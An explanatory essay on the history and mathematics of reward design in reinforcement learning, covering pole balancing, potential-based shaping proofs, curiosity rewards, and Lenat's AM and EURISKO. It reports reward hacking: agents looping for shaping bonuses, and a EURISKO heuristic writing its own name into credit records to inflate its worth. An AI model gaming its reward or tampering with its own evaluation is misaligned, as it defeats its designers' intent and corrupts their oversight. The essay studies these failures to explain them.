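# Where the Rewards and Tasks of Learning Agents Come From

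## What a reward function is, and what people supply to a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score. Researchers used it to build AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go, and companies now use it to train large language models. The field's mathematics covers how a program can raise its score but doesn't specify where the score comes from. For most of the field's history, a person has written it.

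For decades, researchers have looked for other sources of rewards and tasks, including curiosity, human ratings, evolutionary search and, more recently, exercises that language models set for themselves. It is hard to judge whether any of this has made learning programs less dependent on people, partly because a program can depend on people for several different things.

### The parts of the problem

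The agent learns and chooses actions. The environment is everything the agent acts on, together with the rules by which it changes. At each time step, the agent observes the environment's current state and picks an action. One step later, it receives a number, the reward, and is in a new state. The reward function is the rule that turns what happens to the agent into that number. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It specifies which action to take in each state, or how likely the agent is to take each one.

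The agent learns to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards over time. Most researchers discount later rewards, so that the return from time $t$ is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward that comes a hundred steps after the next one counts about 37% as much. Discounting also keeps the sum finite. A reward of +1 on every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 here.

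A value function estimates the return to come from each state. For a policy $\pi$, the true value of a state $s$ is the average return of an agent that starts there and follows $\pi$ from then on:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,\right]$$

### Two ways to reward a balanced pole

In pole balancing, a classic test problem, a pole is hinged to the top of a cart on a short track, and at every step the controller pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, showed in simulation that a system of two simple learning elements could master the task without being told which way to push. Barto, Sutton and Watkins, in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, later described the system's only training information as a "failure signal", which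 arrived when the pole fell past a critical angle or the cart hit an end of the track. Nothing rewarded balancing directly. Jervis and Fallside (1992), who tried the same controller on a physical pendulum in *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller*, described the balancing as a by-product of avoiding a penalty.

Most people who encounter the problem today do so in Gymnasium, a software library of standard test environments. By default, the agent receives +1 on every step, including the step on which the pole falls, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation page *Cart Pole*. Programmers can switch to the older scheme, which gives 0 on ordinary steps and −1 on the last.

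Leaving time limits aside, the two schemes rank every policy in the same order. If the pole falls at step $K$, the failure signal gives a return of $-\gamma^{K-1}$, and the reward per step gives $(1-\gamma^K)/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a fall at step 10 gives a return of −0.91 under the failure signal and 9.6 under the reward per step; a fall at step 100 gives −0.37 and 63.4. Both returns rise as the fall comes later, and the second is always a constant plus a positive multiple of the first.

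Without discounting, this is no longer true. The failure signal then gives −1 whether the fall comes at step 10 or step 400, so the agent has no reason to prefer the later fall. The reward per step still adds up to more when the fall comes later. Under the failure signal, that preference depends entirely on the discount factor.

The reward was one decision among many. Selfridge, Sutton and Barto ran the 1983 learning system again in 1985 and listed their settings in *Training and Tracking in Robotics*, so a comparison is possible.

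| What a person decided | 1985 experiments with the 1983 learner | Gymnasium's current default |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | A signal on failure, nothing otherwise | +1 on every step |
| What counts as failure | The pole falls over, or the cart hits a stop on a 4.8-metre track | The pole tilts more than 12°, or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre |
| Start | Pole upright and still, cart in the middle | Position, angle and both velocities each random between −0.05 and 0.05 |
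| What the agent observes | Which of 162 regions the cart and pole are in | Four numbers: position, angle and both velocities |
| Standard of success | One attempt of 10,000 steps, about 3.3 simulated minutes | A return of 475, with attempts cut off at 500 steps |

None of these entries follows from the physics of poles, and Gymnasium's maintainers have changed some of them. The earlier version of the task stopped at 200 steps and had a standard of 195.

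Selfridge and colleagues also changed the reward. They added a small penalty, a tenth of the penalty for failure, whenever the pole was within 1° of vertical, which is where a person would try to hold it. The share of time the system spent there fell from 22% to 8%. When they raised the penalty, the share fell further, but the system also began to fail more often, because the penalty for failure was now smaller by comparison. The learner was working properly throughout, maximising the reward it received.

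### Primary reward and learned value

A signal that arrives only when the pole falls, after hundreds of pushes, doesn't show the agent which pushes were bad. A reward for each step gives limited help, because a good push and a bad push both earn +1 and differ only in how soon the rewards stop.

The 1983 system handled this with its second element, the "adaptive critic", which learned to turn the rare failure signal into a judgement of every moment. In a slightly simplified form, the critic keeps an estimate $V$ for each state and corrects it after each step:

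$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\left[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)\,\right]$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The first time the pole falls, the state just before the fall gets a lower estimate. The next time the agent passes into that state from some earlier one, the earlier state's estimate drops as well. Bad news travels backwards in this way, until the critic marks states as dangerous long before anything has gone wrong, and the other element adjusts the policy to steer away from them.

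Barto and colleagues borrow two terms from animal psychology, calling the payoffs "primary reinforcers" and the learned estimates "secondary reinforcers". An agent with a well-trained value function can look as if it has worked out for itself what is good and bad. In a sense it has, but everything it worked out is a prediction of a reward that somebody else fixed. The agent can correct a mistaken value function by comparing its predictions with the rewards it receives, but it can't correct a mistaken reward function this way because it has nothing to compare that function with.

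### Where the critic sits

The usual diagram of reinforcement learning has two boxes, the agent and the environment. The agent sends actions to the environment, which returns states and rewards. By convention, the environment includes everything the agent cannot change at will. The reward has to be part of the environment, because an agent that could rewrite its own reward function would have no task left. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) adds that fixing the reward outside the agents lets researchers compare several agents against one standard.

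Taken literally, though, this picture doesn't fit animals, because nothing in a forest sends them numerical rewards. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, call the usual view "seriously misleading" for anyone who wants to relate the theory to animals. They instead draw the organism as a large box containing both the learning agent and an "internal environment". Sensations come in from the outside world, and a critic in the internal environment (the dopamine system is their example) produces the reward and passes it to the agent. The agent's decisions then go out through the internal environment as actions. The textbook convention still holds because the critic, though inside the organism, is outside the learning agent, which cannot tamper with it.

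If the world doesn't issue rewards, as in the new drawing, something must have built the critic. Singh and colleagues say that in animals it was evolution, which hard-wired certain events as rewarding because they mattered for reproduction. They count curiosity and play among these primary rewards because animals explore without first having learned that exploring leads to food. They also had a computer search for good reward functions, as a stand-in for evolution. A programmer built the critic for the pole-balancing agent.

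Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They say that the states, actions and rules of change come with the environment, while the task designer has to craft the reward. This description fits Jervis and Fallside's pendulum, which moved under real gravity, but it fits Gymnasium less well because a programmer wrote the gravity there too.

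### The RL Problem and the Reward Problem

Singh and colleagues say that the theory and algorithms of reinforcement learning apply whatever the source of the rewards, as long as the rewards stay within some bound. They count this as a strength, because the same results apply to hunger, addictive drugs and board games, but also as a weakness, because it puts off the question of what makes a reward function good.

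Mathewson distinguishes the RL Problem from the Reward Problem. The RL Problem is how to maximise a given reward signal efficiently. The Reward Problem is how to turn somebody's loose idea of good behaviour into a signal that produces that behaviour when an agent maximises it. He thinks the field has spent far too much of its time on the RL Problem. The Reward Problem is so small in pole balancing that it's easy to miss, but Mathewson uses the example to show that people still had to decide what was good and bad for the cart and pole, then write a function to match. The problem is much bigger elsewhere. Yu and colleagues note that research environments usually come with a reward already defined, but many real applications have none, or none that anyone can easily specify.

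A reward can also express a goal perfectly and still be useless for learning, because an agent that never reaches a rewarded state has nothing to learn from. For example, a cart-pole agent might earn +1 only after 10,000 steps without a fall. That reward would match the 1985 standard of success exactly, but the agent would very likely never receive it.

Reward hacking means earning high reward without doing what the designer intended. It happens when the designer fails at the Reward Problem and the agent then succeeds at the RL Problem.

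Mathewson reports that some colleagues see no point in asking where rewards come from because, they say, nobody asks researchers in supervised learning (where a program learns from examples with the right answers attached) where the answers come from. He replies that people do ask, and that documentation for datasets now exists partly for that purpose. The colleagues have a point about theorems, since a proof about any bounded reward is useful precisely because it holds whatever the reward's source. But when we judge whether a finished agent succeeded, it clearly matters whether the reward matched what somebody wanted.

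### Five things people may supply

The pole-balancing settings sort into five kinds, and the same five turn up in far larger systems.

1. The objective, meaning what somebody wants from the agent. It is often vague. For the pole it might be "keep it up", though Selfridge and colleagues imagined going on to ask for a still pole, and then for a still pole with the least possible work.
2. The reward signal, the number that the agent actually receives.
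3. The tasks: the starting situations, each with a criterion of success.
4. The environment, whether simulated or built out of metal.
5. The check that the result is what somebody wanted.

The choice of tasks can greatly affect how easily an agent learns. When Selfridge and colleagues trained their system to balance the pole on a track only 2 metres long, it failed more than 250 times on average before it met the standard. When they instead trained it first on the full 4.8 metres, then on 4, 3 and finally 2, it failed 64, 4, 9 and 5 times at the successive stages, or 82 times in all. With the same learner and the same kind of failure signal, a well-chosen order of tasks cut the failures by about two thirds.

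The check is even easier to overlook, because in pole balancing it is almost the same measurement as the reward. Gymnasium's threshold of 475 is simply a total of the rewards. A policy that keeps the pole within 12° while the cart shuttles back and forth can collect all 500 and pass. If the designer wanted a still pole, the score will not reveal the problem, and somebody has to watch the cart or invent another measure. Mathewson regards this kind of human judgement as the one form of evaluation that nobody can remove. (His forecast that the rewards themselves will keep coming from people is a separate claim, and easier to dispute.)

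When a person no longer supplies one item on the list, people often end up supplying another. Yu and colleagues divide the sources of reward into human and AI-generated. In the first group, people may write the function themselves or supply demonstrations or preferences from which a program learns it. AI-generated rewards come from large models, which can be used without consulting a person, but those models learned from an enormous amount of material that people made.

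Human effort can be counted per task or in total. Mathewson is concerned with effort per task, and worries that agents will never learn a wide range of behaviour if each new goal needs a lot of human work on its reward. Suppose a team spends five days writing the reward for each of ten tasks, which makes fifty days. A new method then cuts the work to half a day per task, so the team builds a thousand tasks and spends five hundred days. Effort per task has fallen by nine tenths, but total effort has risen tenfold. Anyone who claims that agents now need less from people therefore has to specify which of the five things they mean, and whether they are counting effort per task or in total.

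## Hand-written rewards and the shaping theorem, 1948 to 1999

In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, the British mathematician Alan Turing described a machine that a teacher could train with two signals, pleasure and pain. The machine starts with an incomplete table of what to do in each situation. When it reaches a gap, it picks an action at random and enters it tentatively. A pain signal cancels all the tentative entries, and a pleasure signal makes them permanent. Turing worked through an example on paper and was a little disappointed, because the training he used didn't much resemble how people teach a child.

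Turing returned to the idea in 1950, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, where he proposed building a machine like a child's mind and then educating it, partly through reward and punishment. He noted that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, each signal gives the pupil only about one yes or no, and a child who had to discover the words of a poem by guessing would be punished a great many times. He therefore wanted a second channel through which the teacher could give instructions.

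In both proposals, a person watches the machine and decides when to send a signal. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, removed the person from training. His checkers program, which he described in a 1959 article, scored each position as a weighted sum of features, such as the number of pieces on each side, and looked several moves ahead for the best score. It learned by playing against a copy of itself. It compared its score for the current position with the score it got by searching further ahead, then adjusted the weights to bring the two closer.

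This procedure only compares guesses with other guesses, so something else has to tie the scores to winning. Samuel fixed the weight on piece advantage rather than giving a reward for winning, so the program in effect played to get ahead on pieces, which usually leads to a win in checkers. He also wrote a list of 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time. It could swap features in and out but couldn't invent new ones, and Samuel knew of no satisfactory way to make it do so. Even so, the program learned to play better than he did.

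### When the rules of a game supply the reward

Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, had less trouble with the reward when he built TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, in the early 1990s. TD-Gammon learned a value function with a neural network, correcting its estimates much as the critic did in the pole-balancing system. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), gives a short account of TD-Gammon for Danish physicists. The program played more than a million games against itself, more than a person could play in a lifetime, and by 1995 it was close to expert level. In one opening situation it played differently from the experts, and mathematical analysis showed that its strategy was better.

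Backgammon suits this kind of learning very well. The rules determine who has won, so Tesauro didn't have to define good play. The reward comes only at the end of a game, but the dice keep moving the pieces forward, so even two very weak players eventually finish with a winner. Self-play also gave the program an opponent of about its own strength at every stage.

People still had to program the game, and Tesauro gave the stronger versions of TD-Gammon features based on human knowledge of backgammon. The rules of a game also don't always fully specify the reward. Mathewson points out that it isn't always clear when a game of Go is over and who has won, even though the reward sounds trivial (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 on every other step). AlphaGo's developers had to pick a version of the rules, Tromp-Taylor, that gives a computable score for any game. It agrees with most other rule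 sets in most cases, but not in all.

### Why a reward for success is hard to learn from

Most tasks don't guarantee that any attempt will succeed. Researchers call a reward sparse if it is zero almost everywhere, and dense if it gives the agent useful information at most steps. Suppose an agent has to make 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, and a wrong choice ends the attempt. If the only reward comes after the twentieth choice, an agent that guesses will receive it about once in a million attempts. Until then every reward is zero, and if the value function also starts at zero, every correction to it is zero too, so the agent is no more likely to succeed on its millionth attempt than on its first. If the designer rewards each correct choice instead, the agent can work out the right option at each point after at most one mistake, and will fail about ten times on average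 before it succeeds.

Randløv describes a further difficulty, which is that the reward is a single number even when the agent's action has several parts. If an agent turns a bicycle's handlebars slightly to the right and immediately receives a penalty, it can't tell whether it should have left them alone or turned them harder. If the penalty comes late, the agent, like the pole balancer, also can't tell which earlier move was to blame.

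In *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, Laud and DeJong (2003) use "reward horizon" to mean, roughly, how far ahead an agent has to look to tell from the rewards which action is better. When the only reward comes at the end of a long task, the horizon is long, and extra rewards along the way shorten it. Shaping means adding such rewards as hints.

A sparse reward does have an advantage. As Randløv says, the designer doesn't need to know the right action. They only have to specify which states are good and which to avoid, so the agent can solve problems that its designer can't. Someone who knew only the rules of chess could in principle train a chess program. A designer who adds hints gives up some of this advantage, because the hints contain the designer's own ideas about how to do the task.

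### Robots, a bicycle and a soccer player

Maja Mataric worked with groups of small robots that collected pucks and carried them home. A real robot can't make a million attempts, so in *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning*, Mataric (1994) did more than reward the robots for delivering pucks. She added rewards for subgoals, such as picking up a puck, and penalties for mistakes, such as dropping one away from home. She also added "progress estimators", which, for example, rewarded a robot for getting closer to home while it carried a puck. The robots learned better with these additions than with the reward for delivery alone.

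Mataric had also made the problem smaller by giving the robots a few ready-made behaviours, such as wandering or heading home. They only had to learn which behaviour to use in which circumstances, not how to move. She had written the behaviours, the list of circumstances and the rewards using her own understanding of how to collect pucks.

Her method worked because she chose the hints well. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen, showed that a hint that looks just as sensible can go wrong. They first taught an agent to balance a simulated bicycle by twisting the handlebars and shifting its weight. Its only reward was a penalty when the bicycle fell over. In the first 151 attempts of one run, it never rode further than 7 metres. Averaged over 40 agents, learning to stay up for 1,000 seconds took around 500 falls. Like the failure signal in pole balancing,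 this penalty is easy to learn from because a beginner falls over constantly.

Next they wanted the agent to ride to a distant goal. A beginner never gets there by accident, so Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, added a reward for riding towards it but no penalty for riding away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reproduces their account that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, each lap brings the bicycle about 60 metres closer to the goal and then takes it 60 metres away again, so the agent was rewarded for the first half of every lap and not penalised for the second.

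The bicycle story has changed a little in the retelling. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), for instance, describes the bicycle as circling the goal. That makes the failure look like a near miss, but the agent had found a way to earn reward for moving toward the goal without getting any closer overall.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) repeats a similar story about a soccer robot. Its designers rewarded it for touching the ball, and it learned to stand beside the ball and vibrate, touching it repeatedly. In both cases the agent found a loop of actions that it could repeat forever, gaining net reward each time.

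### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which hints are safe. They considered a Markov decision process, which is an environment where the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, however the agent got there. The designer picks a function $\Phi$, called a potential, that gives every state a number. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives its usual reward plus a bonus

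$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

A potential is like height on a map. The agent gets a bonus for climbing and loses the same amount on the way down, so walking in a circle earns no net bonus. Ng and colleagues proved that a policy is optimal with the bonus exactly when it is optimal without it.

The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose an agent starts in state $S_0$ and passes through $S_1, S_2$ and so on up to $S_T$. The bonuses it collects, discounted in the usual way, add up to

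$$\left[\gamma\Phi(S_1) - \Phi(S_0)\right] + \gamma\left[\gamma\Phi(S_2) - \Phi(S_1)\right] + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}\left[\gamma\Phi(S_T) - \Phi(S_{T-1})\right]$$

The first bracket contains $+\gamma\Phi(S_1)$ and the second contributes $-\gamma\Phi(S_1)$, so these cancel. The same happens with $\gamma^2\Phi(S_2)$ and every later state except the last, which leaves

$$\gamma^{T}\Phi(S_T) - \Phi(S_0)$$

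If the task goes on forever, $\gamma^T$ shrinks towards zero and takes the first term with it. The total bonus is then $-\Phi(S_0)$. This depends on where the agent started but not on anything it did afterwards. It also holds for every possible route, so chance in the environment makes no difference. For any policy $\pi$, writing $V'$ for the value with the bonus included,

$$V'^{\,\pi}(s) = V^{\pi}(s) - \Phi(s)$$

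The bonus changes every policy's value from a given starting state by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best. Klassen notes that, by the same equation, a good policy that isn't the best stays just as close to it. For example, a policy that falls 5 points short of the best without the bonus also falls 5 points short with it.

The guarantee holds only if the bonus uses the same $\gamma$ as the agent's return. In a task that never ends, $\gamma$ must also be less than 1 and $\Phi$ must be bounded, or the leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(S_T)$ might not vanish. In a task that ends, the leftover term depends on where and when the agent stops, and therefore on its policy. The designer can remove it by setting $\Phi$ to zero in every final state. Without discounting, every policy must also be certain to reach a final state.

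The rule about final states does not increase the agent's total bonus for failing, though it can look as if it does. Suppose $\Phi$ is minus the distance to the goal and a bicycle falls over at distance 3, ending the attempt. Its potential jumps from −3 to 0, so the agent immediately receives a bonus of 3. If it had stayed upright, its bonuses from that point would also have totaled 3, whether or not it reached the goal, but they would have been spread over later steps.

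Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that if a bonus can't be written in this form, there is some environment and some underlying reward for which it makes the agent prefer a worse policy. The reason is fairly easy to see without discounting. A bonus that isn't a difference of potentials must then give different totals along two routes between the same pair of states. Say it gives 3 along the first route and 1 along the second. If the real reward is 1 higher on the second route, the second is better, but the agent will take the first.

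*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) states precisely that this is the only kind of added reward that preserves the set of optimal policies under any transition dynamics (the rules by which the environment changes). It also extends the result to designers who know certain things about those rules. Other researchers have widened the definition of a potential so that it can depend on the action or the time as well as the state. Other kinds of bonus don't always do harm. Mataric's rewards helped her robots, and a small enough bonus often leaves the best policy unchanged. But unlike with a potential, the designer has to check such a bonus against the particular environment.

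### A step towards the goal and back

Suppose an agent is 3 steps from a goal, the potential $\Phi$ is minus its distance from the goal, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. A step towards the goal raises the potential from −3 to −2 and earns a bonus of $0.9 \times (-2) + 3 = 1.2$. The step back earns $0.9 \times (-3) + 2 = -0.7$. This second bonus comes one step later, so it is discounted by a factor of 0.9, and the round trip is worth $1.2 - 0.63 = 0.57$.

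The round trip earns the agent no more reward than standing still. An agent that stays at distance 3 receives $0.9 \times (-3) + 3 = 0.3$ on each step, which with discounting also comes to $0.3 + 0.27 = 0.57$ over two steps. The positive total is therefore no reason to prefer the round trip, because choosing between policies depends on how their totals compare.

The table compares this bonus with two naive ones. The first gives +1 for a step towards the goal and nothing for a step away, as the first bicycle reward did. The second also subtracts 1 for a step away. In all three cases, the underlying task gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the attempt.

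| What the agent does, starting at distance 3 | +1 towards, 0 away | +1 towards, −1 away | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the goal and back | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| Stands still for two steps | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Goes back and forth forever | 5.26 | 0.53 | 3.00 |
| Stands still forever | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Goes straight to the goal, including the reward of 1 | 3.52 | 3.52 | 3.81 |

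Under the first naive bonus, the agent earns far more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. Adding a penalty for moving away removes most of the problem, and in this example the agent would now go to the goal. Each round trip still yields a small net gain, though, because the penalty comes one step after the bonus and is discounted more. The $\gamma$ in the potential-based formula corrects for this. With that formula, the agent collects a total bonus of 3 whether it goes back and forth, stands still or goes straight to the goal. Only reaching the goal adds to that total, by 0.81, which is the real reward discounted over two steps.

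### What a designer still has to choose

The theorem lets a designer give hints without changing which policy is best, but it does not ensure that the hints are useful. If a designer gave every state a random potential, the optimal policy would stay the same, but the agent would be learning from random hints.

Klassen describes a grid-world experiment in which Ng and colleagues tested some sensible potentials. The agent starts in one corner, the goal is in the opposite corner, and each step gives a reward of −1. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. They reasoned that each attempted step towards the goal makes about 0.8 steps of progress, so they divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to estimate the number of steps left, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential. The agent learned faster with this potential than with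 none, and a potential half as large also helped. In a second version, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order on its way to the goal, and the potential rose with each flag it collected.

The flag example shows how to reward subgoals safely. If the potential is higher when a puck-collecting robot is holding a puck, the robot gets a bonus for picking one up and loses that bonus when it drops the puck, so it can't accumulate reward by picking up the same puck over and over.

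In the grid, the researchers already knew where the goal was, that distance was a good guide to it and how often moves would go astray. Designers can generally give better hints the more they know about the solution. The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy. Klassen points out that this choice makes the best achievable value in the shaped task zero everywhere, which would make learning easy. The best action in each state then has an average reward of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent never needs to look more than one step ahead. But writing this function down requires having already solved the task. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) describes a method with the same problem, in which the expert who designs the helpful reward starts with the optimal policy and its value function.

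Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, made it clearer what such a hint amounts to. Many agents learn Q-values, which are estimates of the return from taking a particular action in a particular state. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, the agent corrects $Q(s,a)$ after each step in proportion to the error

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

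Wiewiora compared two agents. The first receives potential-based bonuses. The second receives none, but each of its Q-values starts out higher by $\Phi(s)$. Writing $Q'$ for the second agent's estimates, so that $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)$, its error is

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q'(s',a') - Q'(s,a) = r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

The right-hand side is the first agent's error, including the bonus. Given the same experiences, the two agents therefore always make identical corrections. They also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state, as nearly all such agents do, because adding $\Phi(s)$ to every action's Q-value in a state doesn't change which action has the highest value.

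So a potential is a first guess at the value function. A bad guess does no lasting damage, because experience can correct it, but it can waste a great deal of time. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that when an agent has to find a goal, the search time may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the initial Q-values are too low. If the values are optimistic and the environment has no randomness, the search time grows only polynomially. For tasks with a modest number of separate states, he suggests setting the initial values instead of adding bonuses. Where states vary continuously, as with a robot's joints, he thinks shaping may still be useful.

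The equivalence also narrows an old disagreement about shaping. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* quotes the advice in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook that designers should keep their knowledge of how to do a task out of the reward signal, because an agent may achieve the subgoals without the real goal. Sutton and Barto recommend putting such knowledge into the initial value function instead. For Q-learning, shaping with a potential has the same effect, so their advice is less opposed to shaping than it seems.

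In practice the benefit can be more modest than the grid-world results might suggest. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues compared potential-based bonuses with ordinary ones on a humanoid robot. The potential-based bonuses sped up learning only slightly. Their main advantage was easier tuning, because the results depended less on the size of each bonus.

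Many designers don't use potentials at all, and the mistake in the bicycle reward has recurred. *OVRL-V2* (2023) describes an agent that had to navigate to a goal and stop there facing the right way. Earlier researchers had given it a bonus for turning towards the goal, but only within a certain radius. The agent learned to enter the radius facing away from the goal, turn towards it to collect the bonus, leave, turn away again outside the radius, where there was no penalty for doing so, and re-enter. *OVRL-V2* attributes this behaviour to the fact that the bonus was not a difference of potentials.

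The theorem is even less useful for choosing the underlying reward. It guarantees only that shaping preserves whatever policy that reward makes optimal, even one that nobody wanted. If touching the ball is the soccer robot's real reward rather than a hint, a well-chosen potential will only help the robot learn to vibrate sooner.

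## Curiosity as a reward, 1976 to 2025

Shaping helps an agent only with a task that somebody has already set. In 1976 Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford, finished AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics with no set task and chose what to look into next. AM didn't use reinforcement learning, since it had no return to maximise and learned no policy. But Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, counts it as an early case of something like intrinsic motivation, the psychologists' term for doing a thing for its own sake. Later researchers turned the idea into intrinsic rewards, which are given for events such as surprise or progress in learning, without reference to an assigned task.

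### AM and EURISKO

Lenat's previous program had reproduced one target result perfectly and could do nothing else. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) quotes him as saying that knowing where you want to go "makes it too easy to get there". He picked mathematics for his next program because mathematicians often play with concepts without a particular goal.

The program AM (Lenat, 1976) started with 115 concepts from set theory, such as equality and union. Each concept had about 25 blanks to fill in, for its definition, examples, generalisations and so on, and most were empty at first. Lenat also wrote about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some added tasks to an agenda, such as finding examples of a concept, along with the reasons for doing them. AM repeatedly carried out the task with the best reasons. Other heuristics estimated how interesting a new concept was,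 which determined whether AM developed or dropped it.

One heuristic was to examine the inverse of any interesting function, which led AM from multiplication to divisors. Another was to examine extreme cases, which led it to numbers with as few divisors as possible, the primes. AM had started without any concept of number, and it went on to conjecture that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture), although it could not prove anything.

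After about 200 discoveries, the quality of AM's concepts fell sharply. It began defining things like numbers that are both odd and even, and Johnson reports that the share of worthwhile concepts dropped from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat thought this happened because he had written the heuristics for sets, and AM was now working on numbers. AM could not invent new heuristics to go with its new concepts.

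His next program, EURISKO, therefore stored each heuristic as a concept, so that heuristics could modify other heuristics. Every concept had a worth between 0 and 1,000, which rose and fell with experience. Getting heuristics to modify each other turned out to be much harder than adding one more subject to AM. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown describe only "some successes" after seven years.

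EURISKO's best-known application was in Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a fixed budget. Lenat's paper *EURISKO* lists 146 concepts that he and his colleagues added by hand for the game. The program then fought some 10,000 simulated battles over several weeks. Each morning, Lenat checked the results, encouraged the ideas that looked fruitful and weeded out mistakes. The program settled on a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, which won the national tournament in 1981. A new fleet won again in 1982 under changed rules. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win and the program 40%.

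In Traveller, as in backgammon, the rules decide who has won, which tied a weapon's worth to whether it helped win. The worth of energy guns fell from 500 to 100 because EURISKO found that enough armour made a ship immune to them. A heuristic's worth was easier to inflate. During one run, Lenat noticed a new heuristic whose worth kept climbing, though it did nothing useful. According to Johnson, it looked for the new concepts with the highest worth and wrote its own name into the slot that recorded their creator.

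This is an early case of reward hacking, and it shows why the textbook convention puts the critic out of the learning agent's reach. EURISKO's heuristics could edit the records that determined how much credit each received. Lenat had also hoped the program would improve its own control code, but he reports that its attempts always led to bugs.

It is hard to say how much AM achieved. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used it as an example of an impressive program whose theoretical content was unclear, and called its techniques "somewhat obscure". Lenat agreed that he had described some of the rules too loosely, but maintained that he had reported the control structure accurately.

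Ken Haase, who rebuilt parts of AM and EURISKO at MIT, examined AM's step from sets to numbers. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) attributes this step to a single heuristic that converted any two lists of the same length into identical lists of a repeated symbol. AM used that heuristic only once, and couldn't have used it on its own results. Lenat then named the class of repeated-symbol lists "Numbers". Haase argues that the name supplied a connection to the idea of number that the program hadn't made.

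Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, listed three explanations that Lenat and his co-authors had given in turn for why AM worked and then stopped: the heuristics, the close fit between mathematics and the programming language Lisp, and the amount of common knowledge that a machine needs. Nobody had tested any of them rigorously. Dietterich suspected that AM's basic operations for making concepts produced so many interesting ones that the heuristics hardly mattered. He had some evidence, since a student, Weimin Shen, had rediscovered many of AM's concepts, from addition to logarithms, by applying a set of operations by brute force. If Dietterich was right, AM's success came less from Lenat's rules of interestingness than from his good choice of starting material.

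### Surprise as a reward

In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber, then in Munich, proposed a far simpler source of interest. In *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, he had the agent learn a model that predicts its next observation, and rewarded it when the prediction was wrong. If $o_{t+1}$ is what the agent observes and $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ is what the model predicted, a typical version of the intrinsic reward is

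$$r^{\text{int}}_{t+1} = \lVert o_{t+1} - \hat{o}_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

The agent seeks out what it can't yet predict, and the model learns from what the agent finds. Once a place is familiar, it no longer yields reward, so the agent moves on. Barto quotes Schmidhuber's point that this requires no separate learning system. An algorithm that can learn to keep a pole upright can equally well learn to find surprises. Designers can use the intrinsic reward alone or add it to the reward for a task.

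The weakness is noise. Suppose an agent has two buttons. Button A always rings a bell. Button B rings it half the time, at random. Write $p$ for the true probability of the bell and $q$ for the model's prediction, and count the outcome as 1 if the bell rings and 0 if it doesn't. The average squared error is then

$$p(1-p) + (p-q)^2$$

Learning can shrink the second term to zero by bringing $q$ closer to $p$, but it can't change the first term, which measures how random the button is. The first term is 0 for button A and 0.25 for button B, so an agent with a perfect model of B still earns 0.25 per press on average.

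With a discount factor of 0.99, pressing B forever gives a return of $0.25/(1-0.99) = 25$. If the designer adds this bonus to a task that gives a reward of 1 on completion and then ends, the agent maximises its return by never completing the task. The shaping theorem does not apply, because prediction error is not a difference of potentials. A curiosity bonus does little lasting harm if it fades as the agent learns, but noise stops it from fading.

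### Learning progress

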